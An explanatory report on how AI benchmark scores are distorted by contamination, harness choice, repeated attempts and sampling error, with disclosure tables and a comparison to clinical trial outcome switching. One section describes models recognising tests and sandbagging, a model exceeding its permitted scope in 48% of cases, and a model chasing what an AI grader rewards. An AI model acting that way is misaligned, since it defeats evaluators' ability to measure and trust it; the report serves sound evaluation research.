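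In a better test, people would confirm that the new wording hasn't changed the difficulty. Angulo and colleagues would also have testers decide before scoring which types of change to make, and publish both scores with their margins of error. Even then, rewording would miss much derivative and temporal contamination. For example, a model that has learned from a case report which gene causes a disease can still name the gene when the question is phrased differently.

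### Answers found during the test

Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, and on the benchmarks SimpleQA and GPQA. They logged the web sources the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA and 2–4% in GPQA.

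To check whether the agents had done well on the flagged questions only because these were easier, Han and colleagues reran the agents on the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by roughly 15 points. The effect on the total score is modest because the flagged questions were a small part of each benchmark. On HLE, a loss of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the score by about half a point.

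The true effect could be larger, because the check covered only one site, and only copies there with the benchmark's name in their address. Other people had uploaded many of these copies after the benchmarks' owners restricted access to the originals. Some had removed the canary strings, distinctive text that owners insert so that developers can find the items and exclude them from training. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their search tools could not read its dataset previews. A benchmark's owner therefore cannot certify in advance that a run will be clean.

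Leaks were more common in medical tests, whose questions circulate on exam-preparation sites. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions it was given from MedMCQA, an older benchmark. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark, MedQA.

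Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. That highest figure comes from a set of only 149 HLE questions, so it represents about six questions. Part of their analysis compares questions with and without leaks and assumes that the two groups are equally difficult. Blocking the source, as Han and colleagues did, is therefore stronger evidence of cause. Wang and colleagues also show that testers can find leaks by examining transcripts, the records of an agent's steps. They used another language model to judge whether a retrieved page gave away the answer. When checked against human labels on one benchmark, this method found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

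Memory can also inflate scores on search benchmarks. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well an agent finds information on the web, but The Decoder reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without search tools. Publishing a score without search next to the normal score would show readers how much searching contributed.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers select 500 sound problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests reject correct repairs and that models have trained on the problems and their solutions.

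OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A model can fix the software correctly and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

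These flaws increase the advantage from contamination, because a model trained on the original fix may have learned the name that the tests require. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could solve them from the description alone, the highest possible score without outside knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for improvement without that knowledge.

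OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of the software's release notes. If so, this is derivative contamination, which a search for copies of the test items would miss.

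OpenAI tested three models for direct contamination: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It had GPT-5 question them about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could see the correct repair while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The reproduced material is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI did not publish the number of problems affected or estimate how many points the exposure added, so readers cannot use the result to correct an old score.

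OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It withdrew that recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests, and others had tests that incomplete work could pass.

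The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro by then, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. The tests could have been weak, or the models could have guessed what a strict test required or seen the original code. OpenAI's audit did not distinguish between these explanations.

### Why outsiders cannot rule out exposure

Another common method, the date split, compares a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Truong and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which solved 10 out of 10 older CodeForces problems and none of 10 recent ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, but the recent problems might also have been harder.

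How testers write the questions can also create or hide a difference. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues made two kinds of questions from the same materials. Questions written by a language model showed very different patterns over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the text. The absence of a drop after the cutoff is therefore poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Developers also usually report the cutoff themselves, and later training may add newer material.

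Different methods of checking for contamination can also give very different results for the same questions. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and, for 13.8% of them, found text that overlapped substantially with the question and included the correct answer. They then hid a word or a wrong answer option in each question and asked six models to restore it. This flagged 72.5% of the questions on average. The web search probably missed some copies, and the second method probably flagged too many questions, since people can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence.

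An outsider may be able to show that a model has trained on a test, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models, but cannot show that it hasn't. A model may benefit from an item without being able to recite it, and a different prompt might have drawn out text that the tester's prompts did not. Searching the full training data would settle whether it contains exact copies, but only the developer can do this for a closed model, and even they would struggle to identify every paraphrase or source document. Acquired contamination is easier to investigate, because whoever runs the test has the transcripts.

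### What developers should disclose about training and access

These experiments suggest six disclosures for each benchmark score. None of them requires a developer to publish its training data.

| Disclosure | What to state |
|---|---|
| Training cutoff | The end date of the data for each stage of training, compared with the dates of the test items and of any outcomes they ask about |
| Overlap check | The method, the threshold for flagging an item, the share of items flagged, and the score with and without them |
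| Training on test items or imitations | Whether the training data included items, paraphrases or synthetic problems modelled on the benchmark, and how many |
| Access to held-out items | Who has seen the questions and answers, and whether the developer could log them during earlier tests |
| Reach during the run | Web access, blocked sites, files available to the model, and how the testers monitored the isolation of the environment |
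| Transcript review | Who or what examined the transcripts, how many they covered, how often they found leaked answers, and how they scored those items |

Developers need to report the results of their search for test data benchmark by benchmark, because exposure varies so much between them. A general assurance that they removed test data from training would not be enough. They also need to state the method, because an n-gram check can miss every paraphrase. The question about imitations is separate because a developer could truthfully report no exact copies after training on thousands of near-copies.

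Outside testers can report what the model could access during testing and whether they examined the transcripts, but they depend on the developer for most information about training. The only honest answer about derivative contamination will often be "unknown." Publishing full transcripts would let others look for leaks, but Han and colleagues warn that it can also spread the test items further, so a summary is safer when the items are private.

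*Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ChatPULI, a Hungarian chat model, disclosed that its training data included 7,344 prompts from HuLU, a Hungarian language benchmark. They attributed part of the model's improvement to this exposure. They did not specify whether they had altered the prompts, but the disclosure gave readers enough information to discount the HuLU score and look for evidence elsewhere.

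Osváth and colleagues provided some of that evidence by comparing ChatPULI with Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from. ChatPULI scored lower on four of five benchmarks translated into Hungarian, including GSM8K, where it scored 41.7% to Llama's 55.0%. On OpenHuEval, another set of Hungarian tests, it led on five of eight measures and clearly trailed on only one. The extra training probably improved some Hungarian skills, but the HuLU score alone could not show how much.

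Two other Hungarian teams reported no check for overlap between their training data and their tests. One, which developed the OTP models, built two of its three benchmarks from the same text collection it used for training, and did not report whether it had left the test documents out of training. It also did not release the models, so Osváth and colleagues could not test them. Those scores may be sound, but readers cannot tell how far to discount them.

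## Experiments on how elicitation changes a score

A model's score can change by tens of points without any change to the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model for each test, gives only the 100%.

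ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its aim and plan its moves. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

The choice of harness also changes which model scores higher on the same test of unfamiliar games. On ARC Prize's list, Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7%. With the standard harness, Fable leads by 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal's figures.

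### Two harnesses and six levels of effort

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation gets too long, this harness condenses the earlier part, which is called compaction.

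ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains an unusually complete comparison of the two harnesses. ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort and published the score and cost for each combination.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
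| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

News reports quoted each harness's highest score, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap between them ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort.

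Changing the reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but only 3 with the adapter. A tester who tried only the adapter would have concluded that effort hardly matters for this model. The effect of one setting can depend on another, so a developer can't describe elicitation by listing each setting's typical effect for readers to add up.

The runs at maximum effort cost the least with both harnesses, although higher effort usually costs more. This is probably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves to finish a game. With the standard harness, low effort did worse than no reasoning, but the table has no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

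About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a similar experiment on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why that model had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

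OpenAI had a stake in that result and ran the test itself, on games anyone can play online. The threefold increase is the combined effect of two changes. ARC Prize's later table shows an effect in the same direction and is stronger evidence, because the benchmark's owner did the testing and used games outside the public set.

Tools can change a score too. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. It does not consider them comparable with its human tests, because the people tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

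### Whether a standard setup is fair

OpenAI objects that the standard harness tests the model in a form that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and its products ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. It advises people comparing models to rely on tests with those settings. This advice is reasonable for a customer choosing between products, although OpenAI's own scores rise if testers follow it.

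ARC Prize first replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It later added that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions. That is a legitimate thing to test, but giving every model the same harness does not disadvantage them equally. A comparison of ARC Prize's list with Faisal's figures for the standard harness puts the loss at about 17 points for Claude Fable 5.2, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The standard harness therefore ranks models partly by how well they perform without their earlier reasoning.

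With adapters, all three models scored between 97% and 100%, which leaves almost no room to tell them apart. The models also no longer face the same conditions, because each company's features for managing memory work differently. A model from a company that nobody has built an adapter for would look worse than it should.

In September, ARC Prize decided to report both scores on its leaderboard and label each one. This is the best answer to the dispute, because the standard harness score shows how models compare under one minimal interface, while the adapter score shows how well each model works with the features its maker designed for it. The labels matter as much as the second score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses, but the *Results* page puts scores from both in a single column, including 7.8% for GPT-5.6 from the standard harness and 99.95% for GPT-6 from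 the adapter.

A reader of that column would credit the new model with a gain of 92 points. If ARC Prize didn't change its standard harness in between, about 55 of those points are the difference between the two models under equal conditions, and the other 37 come from changing the harness. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far, because most of the improvement came from the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was open to the opposite complaint, because its opening paragraph said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without mentioning the harness.

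### What a low score shows

A low score is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high one, unless the testers can show that they tried hard to get a better result. A model that solves a problem without having seen the answer is able to solve it, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability or a poor setup.

Transcripts may look very similar whether a model can't learn or can't remember what it learned. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and used 160 replays and reasoning traces to examine how they had played. OpenAI's staff then read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the same way. At first they too thought the model "didn't appear too bright". They attributed much of its confusion to lost memory only after they looked at the harness.

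Poor elicitation does the most harm when the test is for a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a weapon. A developer that wants to advertise a model has every reason to find the settings that give the highest score, but it has a reason to stop looking early if a high score would delay the release or require expensive safeguards. A developer that reports a reassuringly low score should therefore disclose what else it tried and whether the score was still rising with more effort or computing. In ARC Prize's table, the standard score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% and then 62.7% over the three highest effort levels. It had not levelled off, so Astra might score higher than 62.7% even with that harness.

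Another reason for caution is that a model may detect that it is being tested, for example from an artificial scenario, a tidy set of files or a familiar question format. It may then behave better than it would with a real user, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

A simple calculation shows how much a model's score could depend on whether it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the scenarios in a safety test as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the ones it takes for real. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2 × 10% = 2%. If the model takes all its ordinary work for real, the rate there will be 10%, five times as high. Running more scenarios of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 10%.

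OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a result of this kind, from a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. To interpret the drop, a reader needs to know how often each model recognised the test and whether each ran with safeguards. In the sentence that gives both figures, OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without its production safeguards but does not state whether Astra did. The improvement may well be real, but if only Astra had safeguards, the comparison would partly measure their effect.

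Testers can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it recognises a test, and they can compare its behaviour in more and less realistic-seeming scenarios. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Outsiders may also be unable to see the reasoning. ARC Prize notes that its testers cannot see the reasoning the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra, so the setup that gives the higher score also makes it harder to check the reasoning for signs of recognition.

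Models can also adapt to the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression, not an experimental result, but it is a reason to disclose whether a program, a person or another model scored the answers.

### Several attempts at each item

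Let p be the probability that a model solves a particular item on one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a probability p = 30% of solving an item on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A stricter rule would count an item only if the model solves it on all k attempts, which has probability pᵏ. The same model can look excellent or unreliable depending on the rule.

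| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 1% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when the answers are easy to check. A programmer can run the tests on four attempted repairs and keep one that passes. This scoring method makes less sense for medical advice, where the user would see four different answers and not know which to believe.

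The formula applies to single items, and readers can't safely use it to convert one published average into another. Suppose a model averages 30% because it has a 60% chance on half the items and no chance on the rest. With four attempts it will solve 97% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, whereas applying the formula to the 30% average gives 76%. If the model always solves 30% of the items and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing.

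Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra's launch results included a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench's tests of reverse engineering compiled programs. Very different single-attempt rates could produce that score. If every item were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, a rate of 70% would be enough. If Astra solved some items every time and others never, the rate would be 99.2%. The phrase "within four attempts" properly discloses the scoring rule, but users would need the single-attempt score to know what to expect from one try.

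### When majority voting helps

Majority voting, unlike counting any success, does not require knowing the right answer, so a user could do it too. It works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but not directly for essays or programs, where two correct answers rarely match word for word.

When a question has two possible answers, majority voting raises accuracy if the model gets that question right more than half the time and lowers it if the model gets it right less than half the time. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time.

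With more possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, and we take the most common of 64 answers, as xAI did for its Grok 3 chart. If the wrong answers are scattered, with none above 10%, the vote will be right more than 95% of the time. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer half the time, voting reinforces that mistake, and the vote will be right only about 3% of the time.

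A score from a vote over 64 sampled answers approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. This is meaningful, but it differs from the share of sampled answers that are right, and it requires 64 times as many samples. A developer should publish both scores side by side and use the same scoring rule for every model in a chart.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's items are usually a sample of the many that its writers could have used, so the score would have been somewhat different with another sample. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is:

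SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on the 198 items in GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 5.6 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The formula breaks down when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, because it gives a margin of zero. If a model never misbehaves in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the same level of confidence, or about 3% for 100 trials. A developer that reports 0% should therefore say how many trials it ran.

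Running the same items again removes only part of the error. If a model always solves 80% of the 198 items and never solves the rest, every run will give the same score, and the margin stays at 5.6 points however many runs the tester adds. If it instead has an 80% chance of solving each item, averaging four runs halves the margin. Most benchmarks are probably somewhere in between. Counting four runs as 792 separate items would be a mistake, because they repeat the same 198 questions.

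In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies this kind of statistics to language models and makes recommendations for researchers who run the tests. One recommendation concerns items that come in groups. Miller's examples include MGSM, a benchmark that translates the same school mathematics problems into several languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too, so the translations carry less information than the same number of unrelated problems.

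If each group has m items and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose a test has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model scores 80%. Treating these as 2,500 independent items gives a standard error of 0.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 1.9 points. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also group items, since each has several levels. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings, but those six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

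Miller also recommends comparing models item by item when they are tested on the same items. If the benchmark in the earlier invented claim has 200 items, Model A's score of 62% means it solved 124, and Model B's 58% means it solved 116. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the 4-point difference a margin of error of 9.6 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

The items on which the models disagree are more informative. Let b be the number that only Model A solved and c the number that only Model B solved. The standard error of the difference is:

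SE(difference) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If A alone solved 28 items and B alone solved 20, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the 4-point lead is unconvincing. If A alone solved 9 and B alone solved 1, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the same lead. The published scores are identical in both cases. Publishing these two counts would let readers distinguish the cases without revealing any private test items.

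None of these margins accounts for the choice of settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 30 points because they came from different harnesses. An error bar shows how much a score might change with other test items or another run under the same settings, so it is useful only to readers who know the settings.

### What developers should disclose about elicitation

Budget belongs on the list because rankings depend on it. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads testing firm Artificial Analysis's combined index at its maximum effort, but that the leading models tie at 62 at the next level down. Time, tokens and money are easier to compare than named effort levels, since two companies can mean different things by "max". OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra is a good example of reporting time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it gave scores of 72.6% at about 40 minutes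 per task for Astra and 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Disclosure | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested, and whether customers can use it |
| Harness and scaffold | Name, version and any changes, how the model's memory works, and who adapted the setup to the model |
| Standard and adapted scores | Both, with labels, if the developer changed a benchmark's usual setup |
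| Prompt | The full text, or a description if the text would reveal private items |
| Tools | What the model could use, such as code execution or search |
| Attempts | How many per item, the rule for combining them, and the single-attempt score |
| Budget and cost | Reasoning effort, limits on tokens and time, actual cost, and how the tester scored unfinished items |
| Safeguards | Which were active, for each model in the comparison |
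| Signs of test recognition | How the testers looked for them and how often they found them |
| Runs and uncertainty | Number of runs and items, margin of error, allowance for grouped items, and the counts b and c for comparisons |

A developer should fill in the table for every model in a chart, including competitors' models. If it spent weeks adapting a scaffold to its own model and ran the others with default settings, readers need to know that before they look at the ranking. If it copied a competitor's score, it should name the source and mark any settings it doesn't know as unknown.

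Most of these entries take a line each and use information the developer already has, but repeated runs are expensive. The twelve runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $360,000 in total, and running each five times would have cost about $1.8 million. Few outside testers could afford that, and it would be unreasonable to require it for every setting. A tester can still state that a score comes from a single run, estimate the error due to the choice of items, and repeat one of the cheaper settings to see how much the score varies.

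Cost limits can also decide which results readers see. According to a note on its leaderboard, ARC Prize lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, that limit would exclude all twelve of those runs, but the note may date from an earlier version of the test, when runs were cheaper. The same page states that ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as incorrect.

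## Before-and-after and cohort studies of clinical trial reporting

A list of required disclosures helps readers only if people follow it. Medicine has had public trial plans and reporting checklists for more than two decades, and a legal duty to publish results for nearly as long, so researchers can study what happened after each was introduced. Most of their evidence is observational. Some studies compare trials from before and after a rule, and others compare the published papers from a group of trials with their plans.

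### Study 329 and the editors' rule of 2005

In the 1990s, the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 adolescents with major depression. The plan for this trial, known as Study 329, named two primary outcomes, the main measures for judging the drug, and six secondary ones. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than a placebo on any of the eight. The investigators also tested at least 19 other outcomes, and paroxetine did better on four of them. Their 2001 paper described the drug as effective for adolescents.

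Readers of the paper could not see the original plan, so they could not tell that the favourable outcomes had been added later. Outsiders worked this out only after lawsuits revealed the company's documents.

A public register would have made the comparison possible from the start. The US government had opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few investigators used registers until journals required it. In September 2004, a few months after New York's attorney general had sued GSK over paroxetine, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that from 2005 its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. Registration rose sharply, and thousands of other journals now state that they follow the rule. Investigators must therefore file a plan, but nobody is required to compare it with the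 finished paper.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If investigators had been picking favourable outcomes, making them commit to outcomes in advance should reduce the number of positive trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005).

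None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, and all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked positive, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

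Selective reporting is therefore a plausible explanation for the earlier successes. But registration arrived at exactly the point where Kaplan and Irvin divided their trials, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the fall. They examined several possibilities:

- Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, which makes a benefit harder to show. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed, from 60% to 64%.
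- Companies might have had less influence. In fact 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which would tend to produce more positive results, not fewer.
- There might have been fewer promising drugs to test. Kaplan and Irvin thought this unlikely because researchers had already studied nearly all the treatments.
- Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.
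- The institute itself had become more involved. It took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The choice of outcome also changed, but this does not explain the fall. By a count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any illness. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

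The dates in the same tables fit less well with the idea that registration was responsible. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if the entry came before publication, even if the trial had already begun. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registration may have constrained these investigators before they saw their results, but it can't have done so before they started. Some of the later trials also tested much the same treatment (five gave hormones to women), so the 25 results provide less information than 25 unrelated ones would.

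Very large trials also have a low success rate. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow a causal conclusion. Registration probably contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%, but the fall is not a measure of registration's effect.

### Outcomes that still changed

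Comparing register entries with published papers gives a more direct test. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) cites a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor. The investigators originally registered the severity of complications as the primary outcome and improvement in hand tremor after three months as a secondary outcome, but their paper presented the improvement in tremor as the primary outcome. Someone who read only the paper would think the trial's main purpose was to test whether the treatment worked, when it was originally to test whether the treatment was safe.

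Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) reviewed 27 studies in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the registered and the published primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%. In one of the studies, from 2009, Mathieu and colleagues compared 147 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology with their register entries. According to the review, 22 of the papers had a primary outcome that did not appear in the register, and 15 left out one that did.

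Among studies that looked only at trials registered in advance, the median was higher, at 41%. This is probably because investigators who register late, after seeing the results, can enter whichever outcome turned out favorably, and the entry will then match the paper.

The 2023 review pooled many more comparisons, covering 6,314 studies for primary outcomes. It estimated that, on average, 29–37% of studies had a changed primary outcome and 50–75% had a changed secondary outcome (95% confidence intervals). The rate in any one new survey could be from 10% to 68%, because fields and methods differ so much. Later surveys did not report lower rates than earlier ones.

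Only 4–19% of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed it. Where it was possible to tell, 49–66% of the discrepancies favoured statistically significant results, so a good part of the switching did not help the investigators and may have been careless. One weakness of the review is that many of the surveys it pooled did not record whether changes were disclosed, so the headline rates include some changes that were.

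More recent studies found similar rates. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that the primary outcome had changed in 130 of 389 randomly selected trials (33%) that had registered a clear one in advance. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found a discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (27%) published between 2017 and 2021 in 12 journals on digestive and liver diseases. It also found that 41 of the 282 trials in journals that required registration were unregistered.

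The surveys show that switching remained common for well over a decade after the editors' rule, and that few authors told their readers about it. They don't prove that registration had no effect, because there is no good baseline. Before registers existed, outsiders needed confidential documents, such as applications to ethics committees, to make the same comparison.

### COMPare checks five journals

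In October 2015, a team at the University of Oxford began comparing newly published trial papers with the trials' plans and asking journals to correct the record. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the project, which covered all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). All five were on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals.

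For each trial, the team looked for a protocol, the full written plan, dated before the start. If none was public, they used the last register entry from before the trial began. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and noted any new ones. An outcome counted as misreported if it was missing, moved between primary and secondary, or added without being identified as new.

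CONSORT allows authors to change an outcome as long as they declare and explain the change. COMPare therefore counted every declared change as correct reporting, without judging whether the reason was good.

One researcher extracted the data, a second checked them, and a senior academic then repeated the work in a meeting. The work took between one and seven hours per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
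|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

COMPare sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%), but a single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require one, so this figure makes the problem look worse than the other columns do. The reports of 13 trials (19%) omitted at least one planned primary outcome, which is much more serious. Authors declared only about 14% of the new outcomes they added.

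The count of new outcomes also depends on whether each date of measurement is treated as a separate outcome. COMPare followed CONSORT in treating it as one, because patients' conditions vary over time and an investigator could report only the most favourable date. One trial accounts for 21 of the 25 undeclared outcomes in the *BMJ*. It reported depression and anxiety questionnaires at intervals over two years without having specified those dates in advance. The investigators objected, with some justification, that this way of counting exaggerates the extent of switching. A paper that gives the results for every date leaves less room for selection than one that adds 21 unrelated measures.

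Trials in *NEJM* and *JAMA* reported primary outcomes most accurately. They also most often had a public protocol dating from before the trial began, at 86% and 54%, compared with 12.5% in *The Lancet* and none in the other two journals. Authors may take more care when readers can see the full plan, but a pattern across five journals is weak evidence for that.

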